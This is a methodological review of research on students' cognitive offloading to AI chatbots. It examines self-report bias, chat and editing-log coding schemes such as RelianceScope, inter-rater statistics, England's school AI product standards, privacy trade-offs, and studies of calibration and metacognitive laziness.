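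A study of personal advice suggests that people overlook some of the judgements and decisions they hand to AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people with the same people's accounts of how they used AI. It focused on requests for the AI to make a judgement or decision, such as whether to leave a job, rather than to provide information for the person's own decision. When a use of this kind was among someone's three most common, the person ranked it low or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses.

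Many participants were surprised when they saw the analysis of their chats. This suggests they hadn't noticed how they were using AI, although some may have been embarrassed. The participants were general users asking personal questions, so the percentages may not apply to students doing homework.

Asking people how self-aware they are may not reveal whether they over-rely on AI. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (Nizamani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Singh and colleagues in which self-reported metacognitive awareness did not reliably predict people's trust in AI output. Their evaluation of the output depended heavily on whether they knew enough about the subject. Someone who sincerely reports being a careful thinker can still miss an error in an answer about entropy if they don't know the topic well.

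### When one questionnaire supplies both cause and effect

These errors become more serious when researchers use self-reports to explain why students stop thinking. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. The questionnaire covered trust in generative AI, routine use of it and three habits of thought: reflection, wanting to understand why things work, and critical thinking.

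The researchers hypothesised that trust in AI increases routine use, which then weakens all three habits. They tested this with structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships between constructs at once. As predicted, students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported being less engaged in their thinking. Prior experience with AI did not appear to protect them.

But the same students supplied the supposed cause and the supposed effect in one questionnaire. This can create a correlation through shared-method bias, meaning error that affects both scores because the researchers collected them in the same way. Suppose AI use and reflection are unrelated, but some students want to look more diligent than others, so they understate their AI use and overstate their reflection:

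reported use = true use − image
reported reflection = true reflection + image

If each true score has a variance of 80 and the desire to look diligent adds an unrelated variance of 20, the reported scores have a correlation of −20/100, or −0.2. In a sample of 299, that would easily be statistically significant. Shared-method bias can also push the correlation upward. Students who tend to agree with every statement would score higher on both AI use and reflection, which could hide a real negative relationship.

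Even if the relationship between AI use and weaker reflection is real, its direction is uncertain. Routine AI use may weaken reflection, but students who already dislike reflecting may also use AI more. A heavy workload could cause both. Structural equation modelling can estimate the strength of the effects the researchers assume, but a single survey can't establish the direction of those effects.

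Choudhuri and colleagues base the direction of causation on theory. People avoid mental effort when an easy answer is available, and repeatedly turning to AI could make that a habit. This is plausible, but the same theory predicts that people who particularly dislike effort will choose to use AI. The researchers controlled for traits such as risk tolerance and confidence with computers, but those controls don't rule out the possibility that the students disliked effort before they used AI.

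They argue that questionnaires are justified because nobody can directly observe a habit such as reflection, and they adapted their questions from validated scales. Using validated scales helps establish that the questions are about reflection, but it doesn't remove a bias that also affects answers about AI use. Their conclusion is more cautious than their hypotheses. It describes a "potential" cycle in which AI use weakens thinking habits and weaker habits lead to more reliance. If the cycle exists, causation runs in both directions, which makes it even harder to detect with one survey.

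In a 2025 survey, Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, and he proposed that cognitive offloading explains the link. But people who already think less critically may offload more. Liu and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational and contrast it with randomised trials, in which researchers assign access to AI at random.

Surveying students at the start and end of a term would help show whether changes in AI use come before changes in reflection. Measuring AI use with logs and critical thinking with a marked test would remove the bias from self-reporting both. Neither method would rule out a heavy workload as the cause of changes in both AI use and critical thinking.

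### Better reports and what they cost

A list experiment can reduce the pressure to lie. Half the students see four harmless statements, and the other half see those four plus one about cheating with AI. Each student reports only how many are true of them. If the average is 2.0 for the short list and 2.3 for the long one, about 30% have cheated, but nobody has revealed which statements apply. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found that students concealed AI cheating when asked directly.

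A list experiment protects students' privacy but gives a less precise estimate. With 150 students per list and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the margin of error would be about 23 percentage points. Asking all 300 directly would reduce it to about 5, although their answers might be biased. A list experiment also gives no score for individual students, so a researcher can't check whether those who cheated did worse on an exam.

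Researchers can also use chance to conceal individual answers. For example, students can toss a coin in private, then say "yes" if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails. Imas notes that such methods work less well when people don't want to admit something to themselves. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on social desirability bias, warns that remedies can also confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

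Students have less to remember when they are asked about specific tasks. Nizamani and colleagues surveyed computing students after each of seven assignments, asking how many prompts they had sent, what role the AI had played and how they had checked its output. But of the 332 students who consented, the analysis included only the 211 who completed all seven assignments. If disengaged students were more likely to skip an assignment, the results would look too favourable. The surveys were also part of a course designed to make students reflect on their AI use, so the surveys may have changed the behaviour they measured.

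Asking about a specific task also does not remove students' temptation to look careful. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* treats students' reports of checking AI output only as supporting evidence, on the grounds that students are more likely to exaggerate how much they check AI output than how much they use AI.

Donated chat logs don't rely on students remembering their use or admitting to it, although embarrassment can still affect who donates. Researchers can also use the logs to check questionnaire answers against behaviour, as Hou and colleagues did for some of their high scorers. But samples tend to be small. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,536 messages from only 36 undergraduates.

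People who donate their ChatGPT histories to researchers aren't necessarily unusual. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), donors and non-donors reported using ChatGPT about equally often, although all of them were established users who had passed an earlier selection. Missing activity was a larger problem, because 76.5% of the donors also used another chatbot more than once a month, and a ChatGPT export doesn't include those conversations. If a student says he pasted an essay from a chatbot but his ChatGPT history doesn't contain one, he may have used Gemini.

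## Detecting offloading in chat and editing logs

A chat log includes the one-line requests that students tend to forget, and an editing log records what they did with the replies. Neither log measures offloading directly, so a researcher has to divide it into events, label each event, and check whether other people reading the same log would choose the same labels.

### From messages to codes

The simplest approach is to search for telltale words. *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (2025), an evaluation of a chatbot in vocational education, flagged 672 of 1,674 student messages (40.1%) as dependent because they contained phrases such as "give me" or "answer". This measure would also flag "Give me a hint, but don't tell me the answer" and "Is my answer right?"

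Researchers can avoid such mistakes by reading the log with a codebook, a list of labels with definitions and examples. They first divide the log into segments, and the size of the segments affects the result. Zheng and colleagues treated everything a student and ChatGPT wrote about one quiz problem as a single segment. *Patterns of Student Cognitive Offloading to AI in Higher Education*, an analysis of 3,047 ChatGPT messages from 46 undergraduates, classifies each message separately. Suppose a student sends ten messages about an equation and asks for the full solution only in the last one. The share of segments containing a request for a solution is 10% if each message is a segment and 100% if the whole conversation is one segment.

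Two or more people then code the same segments separately. If they often disagree, the codebook may be too vague, or the log may not contain enough information to settle the question. The percentage of matching codes overstates how well they agree, because people sometimes match by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

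Suppose two coders each label 70% of segments "no offloading", 20% "light" and 10% "heavy". If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 54% of segments (49% + 4% + 1%). Actual agreement of 72% would give a kappa of only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati (2026), in *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, sorted students' AI use into types such as "clarifying concepts" and "generating ideas". When two of the researchers first coded the material separately, their agreement was no better than chance, at between −0.01 and 0.03 on a statistic similar to kappa. They then rewrote the definitions, merged two overlapping types, split another and discussed every remaining disagreement until they reached consensus. Because they reached it through discussion,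 this consensus doesn't show that two new coders would agree.

Reading thousands of segments takes a long time, so researchers often have a model code the rest. They train it on the human codes, or give a large language model the codebook and a few examples, and then compare its labels with human codes for segments it has not seen. A common measure of success is F1, which combines two proportions:

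precision = segments flagged correctly ÷ all segments the model flagged

recall = segments flagged correctly ÷ all segments it should have flagged

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing how common the coded behavior is. Suppose human coders find offloading in 90 of 150 segments, and a model flags 100 segments, 76 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.76, its recall is 0.84 and its F1 is 0.80. A useless model that flags all 150 segments would have a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1, giving it an F1 of 0.75.

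A model that codes one kind of conversation well may fail on another. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) cites Misiejuk and colleagues' warning that language models can be unreliable at coding educational talk when the right code depends on context, so researchers need to recheck them for each new task.

### How RelianceScope codes a log

Jin and colleagues' *RelianceScope* codes what a student asks for separately from what she does with the reply. Each segment is a run of messages about one piece of knowledge, such as how to add an item to a list, together with the student's edits to that part of her work. Coders assign each segment one of three help-seeking modes and one of three response-use modes, which makes nine possible patterns.

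| Mode | Help-seeking | Response-use |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Pastes in the instructions or asks for the answer | Pastes the reply, retypes it, or reads it and moves on |
| Active | Asks about a specific error or piece of knowledge | Customises the reply, corrects her own draft, or asks what part of the reply means |
| Constructive | Tests a hypothesis or asks for a hint or an example | Experiments with the reply or uses it to create her own work |

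Suppose Marta is building a web page with a to-do list and needs a button that adds a task. She copies the instructions into the chatbot, gets six lines of code and types them into her editor. Her help-seeking is passive because she left the AI to work out what help she needed. Her response-use is also passive because, although the log contains no paste, successive snapshots of her code grow until they match the AI's reply.

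Next, Marta has to let users delete finished tasks. She thinks filter(), which keeps only some items in a list, would do this. She asks the AI whether she is right and requests an example from a different program, which is constructive help-seeking. The AI shows her how to remove sold-out items from a shopping list. She pastes the code and changes the variable names to suit her tasks, which counts as active response-use.

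Two features of the codebook make Marta look less reliant than she might be. If she had asked what one line of the first reply meant, coders would have marked her response-use for that segment as active, because they choose the least reliant mode they can find. Renaming variables is also weak evidence of analysing code, since a student would also do it to hide copying.

### How often students were passive

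Jin and colleagues tested the framework in a university web programming course, where students spent 20 minutes building a to-do list with a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini. The data from 79 students included 1,362 chat messages and 2,708 records of code edits, which three of the researchers coded as 427 segments. In the final round of coding, they agreed on 83.6% of help-seeking codes and 71.6% of response-use codes. These figures include agreement by chance. If the codes were as unevenly spread as in the earlier example, 71.6% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.38.

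The most reliant pattern, passive in both help-seeking and response-use, was also the most common, at 44.0% of segments. A student pasted the instructions into the chat and then pasted the reply into the editor in only 46 of these roughly 188 segments, so the 44.0% isn't the share of code that students copied. The other segments could include a student who retyped the code and one who read an explanation closely, understood it and moved on.

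In 46% of segments, students sought help in one mode and used the response in another. One student repeatedly pasted in the task instructions but then wrote the code himself, using the replies as a guide. A researcher with only the chat log would have classified him as highly reliant. Students who asked more engaged questions tended to use the replies in a more engaged way, but the association was only 0.092 on a scale from −1 to 1.

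A test before the activity showed which parts of the material each student already knew. Students relied on the chatbot in similar ways whether or not they knew the material. Jin and colleagues find this worrying, because students could have left what they knew to the chatbot and saved their effort for what they didn't. The 44% therefore includes both segments in which a student probably lost little by being passive and segments in which she may have missed something new.

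The researchers then gave 150 segments to six language models. Gemini 3 Flash with nine worked examples had the best F1 for passive help-seeking (0.807), and Gemini 3 Pro with no examples had the best F1 for passive response-use (0.760). Jin and colleagues describe these scores as comparable to human agreement, but F1 and percentage agreement are different quantities. A fairer comparison is the percentage of segments for which the model chose the correct one of the three modes, which was 72.0% for help-seeking and 63.3% for response-use with the same two set-ups, several points below the agreement between people.

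F1 for a single mode can make a model look more accurate than it is. Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, picked the right help-seeking mode for only 54.0% of segments but still had an F1 of 0.751 for the passive mode. Newer models would probably beat all of these scores. But if people disagree on more than a quarter of response-use codes, some of the remaining errors come from ambiguity in the log or the codebook, which a better model can't remove.

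### Links between coded use and learning

If passive use reduces learning, students who were passive more often should score lower on a later test without AI. Jin and colleagues gave students ten multiple-choice questions after the activity. Each additional segment in the most reliant pattern was associated with a score only 0.017 points lower (confidence interval from 0.207 points lower to 0.173 points higher). The clearest negative result was for students who asked specific questions and then copied the replies. They scored 0.615 points lower per segment. Students who pasted in the instructions but did their own work with the replies scored 0.371 points higher per segment.

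These results are weak evidence that what students do with a reply matters more than how they ask for it. The analysis tested nine patterns at once, so one or two could stand out by chance. The average score was also 9 out of 10, which left little room for differences between students. The researchers decline to draw firm conclusions.

Park and colleagues had better tests in their study of 68 undergraduates, which covered two terms of a course on reading and criticising research papers. Students could use AI for weekly assignments if they submitted their prompts and the output, and 23 reported doing so at least once. The students also sat three midterm exams in class, with the same kinds of task and no AI.

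| Exam | Average of students reporting no AI use so far | Average of students reporting AI use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm 1 | 79.6 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Midterm 2 | 74.7 | 70.6 | 4.1 |
| Midterm 3 | 82.2 | 80.5 | 1.8 |

Only the first gap is too large to attribute easily to chance. Scores followed a similar pattern when students were grouped by type of use. On the first midterm, the seven students who mostly brought their own drafts or ideas to the AI scored about ten points higher than the 14 who mostly had it generate ideas, summaries or answers. The two groups' scores then converged. With so few students, Park and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance.

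The evidence from individual students is mixed. After the first midterm, one student began having AI summarise nearly every paper, and her scores fell from 65% to 48% and then 38%. Another used AI mostly to generate whole answers, but that student's scores rose from 54% to 82% before slipping to 78%.

Park and colleagues suggest that students learned from the exams how to use AI without harming their results. They may be right, since the exams showed students what they could do alone. But students chose whether to use AI, so those who found the papers hardest may have turned to it first and then caught up as they got used to the exams. The logs are also incomplete because students submitted them themselves. The researchers think students rarely hid AI use because disclosing it carried no penalty. But two-thirds of the students reported no AI use at all, and anyone who pasted in a whole answer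 could have left it unreported.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* reports a third set of mixed results, from Rinja and colleagues' reanalysis of StudyChat, a collection of students' ChatGPT conversations from a university AI course. Students who pasted in more of the assignment text had lower grades, and those who received more explanations had higher ones. But in a broader model based on students' help-seeking strategies and the roles they gave the AI, no variable significantly predicted grades.

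### Asking students why they sent each message

These links may be weak partly because students send the same prompt for different purposes. A student who types "Summarise this paper" may not intend to read it, or may have read it twice and want to check her understanding. *Patterns of Student Cognitive Offloading to AI in Higher Education* runs into this problem when it classifies messages by Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks kinds of thinking from remembering to creating. The most common level was "Analyse", at 27% of messages, and the study concludes from this that students routinely outsource complex thinking. But a student may have to do a good deal of analysis herself before she can ask an analytical question.

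Yiran Cui and colleagues dealt with this by asking 24 university students to explain the reasoning behind each of their 688 messages in 120 real AI conversations, according to Hardman (2026) in *How to Design Around Cognitive Offloading*. The researchers then coded the kind of thinking each message involved. When students worked to deadlines and grades, 64.6% of their AI use replaced their own thinking, compared with 5.3% when the same students explored something out of interest.

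The gap is unlikely to come from a difference between lazy and diligent students, because the comparison uses the same people in both situations. It also suggests that a log from one assignment is a poor guide to how a student uses AI in general. However, the gap can't be attributed to deadlines alone, because people also ask different kinds of questions when they are curious. Hardman doesn't say whether the percentages count messages or conversations.

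The study also found that students never judged the quality of an idea or built on one in the 127 messages from replacement use, but this may largely reflect how the coders sorted the conversations. Hardman describes replacement use as pasting in the assignment and taking what comes out. If the coders used that definition, they would have put any conversation in which the student judged the AI's ideas into another category.

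For *From cognitive outsourcing to reallocation*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked 38 undergraduates in Japan and China to open their chat histories and explain each step of their work on an essay assignment. Sixteen used AI to get work done quickly, 31 to find information, generate ideas or revise their writing, and eight to deepen their understanding. These groups overlap because many students had more than one purpose. Two researchers coded the interviews separately and agreed closely on the main categories, with a kappa of 0.91. Only one of them coded the chat logs, so there is no kappa for those.

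Students' explanations of their prompts have some of the problems of self-report. Students have less to remember when they can see the messages, but they may still invent a respectable reason for a prompt they sent without thinking. *It's OK Because* (2026), a study of AI in academic writing, also asked students what they had expected the AI to answer. That question is harder to dodge than "why?", because a student who expected a finished paragraph can't easily claim to have wanted feedback.

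The finished work can be even more misleading than the prompts. Kontorovich and Wallach (2026), in *What the submission does not show*, compared 59 chat logs with the solutions that 23 linear algebra students submitted afterwards. Most of the solutions stayed close to the AI's text. One student, who had to prove or disprove that any square matrix is the sum of an upper and a lower triangular matrix (with only zeros below or above the diagonal, respectively), submitted nearly the same solution as the AI's. But she had first asked what a term in the problem meant, spotted another unclear term in the reply, and asked the AI to check her own conjecture.

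A program that measured the overlap between her solution and the AI's would have grouped her with students who pasted in the problem and copied the reply. Her chat shows that she did some of the mathematical work, but not how much of it she could repeat alone. Kontorovich and Wallach also found that ten of the 15 students who completed all three tasks changed their main way of prompting between tasks. Like Cui and colleagues' results, this is a reason not to label a student "passive" from one log.

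### England's product safety standards

Software companies may soon be measuring pupils' offloading on a much larger scale. On 19 January 2026, the Department for Education added a section on cognitive development to *Generative AI* (2025), its safety standards for AI products in England's schools and colleges. The standards are guidance for suppliers rather than a measure for researchers, but the department expects products for learners to detect and track offloading, and to regularly tell teachers how often learners request it and how much the product delivers.

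The standards give four examples of actions to detect: clicking a button that reveals a full solution, pasting text into an answer box, accepting an automatic completion that fills most or all of the answer, and choosing an option such as "complete this for me". A product can record all four without interpreting any language, which avoids disagreements between human coders. However, these actions would miss some of the behaviour that RelianceScope's codes capture.

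| What the student does | Named sign recorded? | RelianceScope code |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes the AI's code unchanged | Yes, a paste | Passive response-use |
| Retypes the AI's code by hand | No | Passive response-use |
| Types "give me the code" into the chat | No button or option to record | Passive help-seeking |
| Reveals a full solution, then experiments with it | Yes, a reveal | Constructive response-use |
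| Pastes in a paragraph she wrote in another program | Yes, a paste | None, as no AI was involved |

Marta's retyped code would therefore not count, while a classmate who drafted her own essay in Word and pasted it into the answer box would look as if she had offloaded it. The four actions are only examples, so a supplier could add others. It could use a classifier to find requests in the chat, or compare the student's final answer with the AI's output. The comparison would catch Marta, but it would also flag students who independently wrote the only sensible six lines of code, and it would treat the linear algebra student as having copied.

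The standards don't define how to calculate the rate, so suppliers also have to choose a method. Suppose a pupil works on ten problems and sends 40 messages, four of which ask for full solutions to two of the problems. Her rate is 10% if the product counts messages and 20% if it counts problems. Two schools whose products use different methods couldn't compare their figures, and a school that changed supplier might see its reported rate double even if its pupils behaved the same way.

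The amount delivered measures what the AI provided, but learning depends on what the pupil did with it. A product that follows the rest of the standards will deliver less, because the Department for Education expects products to start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. A low figure might therefore mean that pupils are thinking for themselves, or that the product refused most of their requests. Under the standards, products should report requests and deliveries separately, which at least lets a teacher see the refusals.

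The standards address offloading, but the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology concluded in a 2026 briefing on AI in schools that whether AI increases offloading in education "has yet to be established". It found little evidence on school-age children and said the main gap was long-term research that could separate better task completion from lasting changes in thinking.

The standards can still be reasonable, because a government can ask for precautions before researchers have measured a harm. But researchers can't answer POST's question from product reports alone, because the reports don't record how much pupils offloaded before they had AI, when they could copy from a friend or a website. They would need a comparison group to find out whether AI has increased offloading, and later tests to find out whether the offloading matters.

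### What leaves no trace

A product can log only what happens inside it. Jin and colleagues dropped 11 chat logs, about one in eight, from their analysis because the students had copied code from somewhere else, presumably a general-purpose chatbot. Excluding these logs was sensible, since the chats with the course's chatbot didn't show how the students had produced their code. But these students may have been among the most reliant in the class, so leaving them out probably made the class look less reliant than it was.

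The same gap could mislead a school whose approved chatbot gives only hints. Pupils who want answers can open ChatGPT on their phones, and the school's logs will show less offloading. Donated histories cover more of what students do with a general-purpose tool. Ammari and colleagues collected complete account exports, with an average of 45 sessions per student, so students couldn't share only the conversations that made them look good. But researchers receive such histories months later, too late to help a teacher who wants to know about this week's homework.

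Students can also think away from a screen. A student might spend an hour sketching an argument on paper and then ask an AI to turn her notes into an essay, but the log would contain only one request for an essay. Yan and colleagues argue that log studies in general separate AI use from the reading, drafting and reflection around it.

A long pause in a log is hard to interpret because it may mean either confusion or deep focus, as Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026) point out in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*. They had surveys, screen recordings and more than 7,000 logged events from 36 graduate students doing data analysis, and used a language model to group the events into meaningful episodes. The actions before and after a pause make some explanations for it more likely than others. A student who pauses for two minutes and then fixes an error in the AI's code was probably reading it, but if she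 pastes the code unchanged, she may have checked every line or been distracted.

### Watching changes behaviour and costs privacy

Students may also use AI differently because they know someone is recording them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their students knew about the logging, and the activity was part of a graded assignment. Some students may have asked more careful questions than they would have asked ChatGPT at home.

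Students may change their behavior more if they see their results. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment in which some learners received a summary after certain problems, showing what they had asked the AI and which parts of the method they had worked through themselves. A bar placed their work somewhere between "All with you" and "Mostly the assistant". This feedback reduced offloading. That is good for teachers, but a researcher who shows students their scores is no longer measuring how they would have behaved without seeing them. If the scores have consequences, students also have a reason to change only what the software detects. For example, a student who learns that her teacher receives a count of pastes could retype the AI's text instead.

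More detailed monitoring would catch some of this but collect more data about each child. A product that counts clicks on a "show solution" button needs to store very little. To detect retyping, it has to keep the AI's replies and a running record of what the pupil types, including deleted sentences. The Department for Education already expects products to log prompts and responses, record how long each learner uses them, and report on learners' emotional engagement without directly disclosing what they wrote. It also expects suppliers to assess privacy risks, explain in age-appropriate language what data they collect, and store no more than monitoring and safeguarding require.

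Removing names from chat logs only partly protects pupils, because they may mention an illness or a quarrel at home while asking for help with an essay. Ammari and colleagues recognised this risk. They removed identifying details from the chat histories students donated and kept no key linking each history to its donor. This protected the students but made it impossible to match their chats with later exam results. Researchers who want to know whether offloading harmed anyone's learning have to keep such a key, at least until the exam.

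Schools can't avoid the effects of observation by monitoring children in secret, because the standards refer suppliers to the UK data regulator's code on services for children, under which children should be clearly told if someone is tracking or monitoring them. Some children will respond to being told by using a different chatbot for their homework.

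## Measuring metacognitive disengagement

A log can record that a student pasted a chatbot's paragraph, but not whether she had a plan for it or noticed that she didn't understand it. Researchers have tried to measure metacognitive disengagement by looking for three problems, each easy to confuse with something harmless.

| Problem | How researchers measure it | What it can be confused with |
|---|---|---|
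| The learner plans and checks less during the task | Logs of planning and checking, or asking her to think aloud | Leaving some checks to the AI and doing others herself |
| She misjudges how much she knows | Confidence ratings and predicted scores, compared with results | Judging correctly how well she does with the AI |
| She is unwilling to make the effort | Questionnaires on effort and avoidance | Needing less effort because the tool helps |

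In the strict sense, learners are disengaged only if they plan and check their work less. Unwillingness to work may cause this, and it may lead learners to misjudge what they know, but each of these three problems can also occur alone. For example, a keen student can work all evening without noticing that she has misunderstood entropy, and a student who hates homework may know exactly which chapters he hasn't learned.

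### Planning and checking in the logs

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, introduced the phrase "metacognitive laziness" after a laboratory experiment with 117 university students. The students, who all spoke English as a second language, had two hours to read about AI and two teaching methods and write a short essay on education in 2035. They then had an hour to revise it. Everyone worked under the same conditions in the first two hours. For the revision, the researchers randomly assigned students to four groups:

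- *Control:* no extra help.
- *ChatGPT:* a chatbot set up to give advice without writing the essay.
- *Human expert:* a live chat with an experienced teacher of academic writing.
- *Checklist:* tools that commented on spelling, style, originality and content when the student clicked for feedback.

Software recorded page views, clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes. The researchers used fixed rules to convert these records into actions, and then matched the actions to learning processes. For example, opening the marking criteria and scrolling through them was an "instruction" action, which counted as orientation (finding out what the task requires).

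| Process | Examples of what counted |
|---|---|
| Orientation | Opening the task instructions or the marking criteria |
| Planning | Writing a plan in the planner tool |
| Monitoring | Looking at the timer, rereading notes |
| Evaluation | Leaving the essay to consult the instructions and then returning to it; using the checklist after writing |
| Reading | Reading or rereading the source material |
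| Elaboration and organisation | Writing the essay, labelling notes |
| Other | Chatting with ChatGPT or the expert |

During the revision, all three groups with help wrote more than the control group, who worked alone, and consulted the instructions and criteria more often (orientation). They did not differ from the control group in planning or monitoring, and only the checklist group did more evaluation. Fan and colleagues therefore report no drop in any of these three processes among students with ChatGPT.

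Their evidence for metacognitive laziness is mainly the order of the processes. They calculated how likely each process was to follow another, such as how often students went from writing to the instructions. Students with ChatGPT kept moving back and forth between their essay and the chatbot. Students with the expert moved more between writing and reading, and between orientation and evaluation.

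Such probabilities can fall even if students check their work as often as before. Suppose Nora stops writing 40 times while revising alone, 20 times to consult the criteria and 20 times to consult the reading. With a chatbot, she stops 100 times, 20 for the criteria, 20 for the reading and 60 for the chatbot. Her probability of going from writing to the criteria drops from 50% to 20%, although she consults them just as often.

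The comparison with the expert group is fairer, because those students also had someone to chat with. But ChatGPT answered within 10 to 30 seconds, and students who had to wait longer for a human expert may have reread the sources in the meantime. The researchers also highlighted differences of more than ten percentage points, a cut-off that doesn't account for chance.

The coding rules cause another problem. The researchers coded clicking for checklist feedback after writing as evaluation, so the checklist group's high score partly results from the definition. When a student asked ChatGPT which criterion her essay failed to meet, they coded it as "Other", although she was doing much the same thing. Their definition of evaluation also includes saying that one's own work is correct, which click data can't capture.

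### Better essays, similar test scores

Two tests accompanied the essay. One had ten questions on AI in education, which students answered before and after the task. The other had ten questions on AI in healthcare, to see whether they could transfer what they had learned.

| Group | Essay before revision (out of 25) | Essay after revision | Gain | Knowledge test, before and after | Transfer test |
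|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.67 | 16.30 | 1.63 | 49%, 69% | 78.5% |
| ChatGPT | 13.54 | 17.14 | 3.60 | 48%, 67% | 78.2% |
| Human expert | 14.92 | 16.40 | 1.48 | 53%, 66% | 77.1% |
| Checklist | 14.37 | 15.77 | 1.40 | 46%, 62% | 77.7% |

The checklist group's final essay score was calculated by adding its gain to its starting score, because the paper's appendix prints the starting score twice. The paper also lists 30 students in the control group and 27 in the checklist group in one place, but reverses these numbers in another. These errors don't change the main result, that essays improved most with ChatGPT.

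The ChatGPT group began 1.12 points behind the control group and finished 0.85 points ahead, so more than half of its advantage in score gain comes from its lower starting point. Fan and colleagues also saw some students copy sentences from the chatbot despite its restrictions, which means part of the gain reflects ChatGPT's writing.

The groups did not differ significantly in knowledge gain or transfer. Fan and colleagues argue that the transfer result supports their concern about offloading metacognition, since better essays did not bring better transfer. But the ChatGPT group did not do significantly worse than the others either. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the difference in transfer between the ChatGPT and control groups has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss or gain. Students also had ChatGPT for only the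 last of three hours, after they had done most of their reading.

### Laziness or a sensible division of work?

Even a clear drop in logged checks wouldn't show whether students were lazy. Nora is writing in her second language, and ChatGPT may be better than she is at spotting where her essay misses the criteria. If she lets it find the problems and spends her time deciding how to fix them, she may be using the hour well. But if her course is meant to teach students to judge their own drafts, she is missing practice in the skill she came to learn.

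A researcher could find out more by adding a false criticism to the chatbot's feedback, such as a complaint that the essay ignores a topic that Nora spent a whole paragraph on. If she is still judging her own work, she should reject it. The researcher could then ask her to find the weaknesses in a new draft without AI. If she found as many as students who had revised alone, leaving the first round of checks to ChatGPT probably did her little harm.

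Fan and colleagues did neither, and they list the lack of a targeted measure of metacognitive laziness as a limitation. In their abstract, they claim only that ChatGPT may "potentially trigger" it. The experiment provides good evidence that students organise their revision differently when they have a chatbot, but little evidence that they think less about it.

### Calibration and resolution

To find out whether learners misjudge their knowledge, researchers ask how confident they are and then mark their answers. The simplest score is calibration bias:

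calibration bias = mean confidence − mean accuracy

A positive bias means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. But a student can have no bias and still not know which of her answers are wrong. Suppose Nora and Oskar each get six out of ten questions right. Nora reports 60% confidence on every question. Oskar reports 90% on each of his six right answers and 15% on each of his four wrong ones. Both average 60%, so both have a bias of zero.

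Oskar's ratings are much more useful than Nora's, because he can use them to see which four topics to revise. They have high resolution, meaning that confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, while Nora's have none. Some researchers call resolution metacognitive sensitivity.

AI makes it harder to choose which accuracy to use in the formula. Suppose Nora now takes a quiz with a chatbot, reports an average confidence of 85% and gets 80% of the questions right. On an equally difficult quiz without AI, she gets 55%.

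| Whose performance is she judging? | Confidence | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own with the chatbot | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Her own without it | 85% | 55% | 30 points |

If the researcher asked how likely each answer was to be right, the correct figure is 5 points, and Nora judged herself well. The 30-point figure would be correct only if she had said she could get 85% by herself, so the researcher has to ask about unaided performance separately. If Nora predicts 60% without AI, her bias is 5 points on both questions, and she understands exactly how much the chatbot is helping her.

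### Do people overestimate themselves more with AI?

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked adults recruited online to solve 20 logic problems from the LSAT, a law school admission test. In the second of two experiments, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked without it. Participants in both groups rated their confidence on a slider after each problem and estimated at the end how many they had got right. The researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates.

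| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated score (out of 20) | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Actual score | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence on right answers (0 to 100) | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Confidence on wrong answers (0 to 100) | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| Resolution (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People working without AI overestimated their scores by about as much as ChatGPT users did, although the university's press release has the headline *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. ChatGPT users scored 3.6 points higher than the others and estimated their scores 3.5 points higher, so on average they seem to have allowed for its help almost perfectly.

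The idea that AI increases overestimation comes from the first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which all 246 participants used ChatGPT. The researchers compared them with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without it in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues. In a statistical model, the bias was about twice as large with AI. When the researchers recruited their own comparison group for the second experiment, they could not distinguish the two groups' biases.

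Resolution was also about equal with and without ChatGPT, and poor. AUC (area under the curve) measures resolution as the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was about 0.62, so people had only a slight sense of which answers to doubt.

The slider ratings are less suitable for calculating calibration bias because the slider ran from "unsure" to "certain". Someone who sets it to 80 may mean "fairly sure" rather than "I would be right on eight out of ten problems like this". Subtracting accuracy from average confidence gives a bias of roughly 18 points with ChatGPT and 27 without, which would make AI look beneficial, but this calculation treats the ratings as percentage chances of being right. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on which answers a person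 was more confident in.

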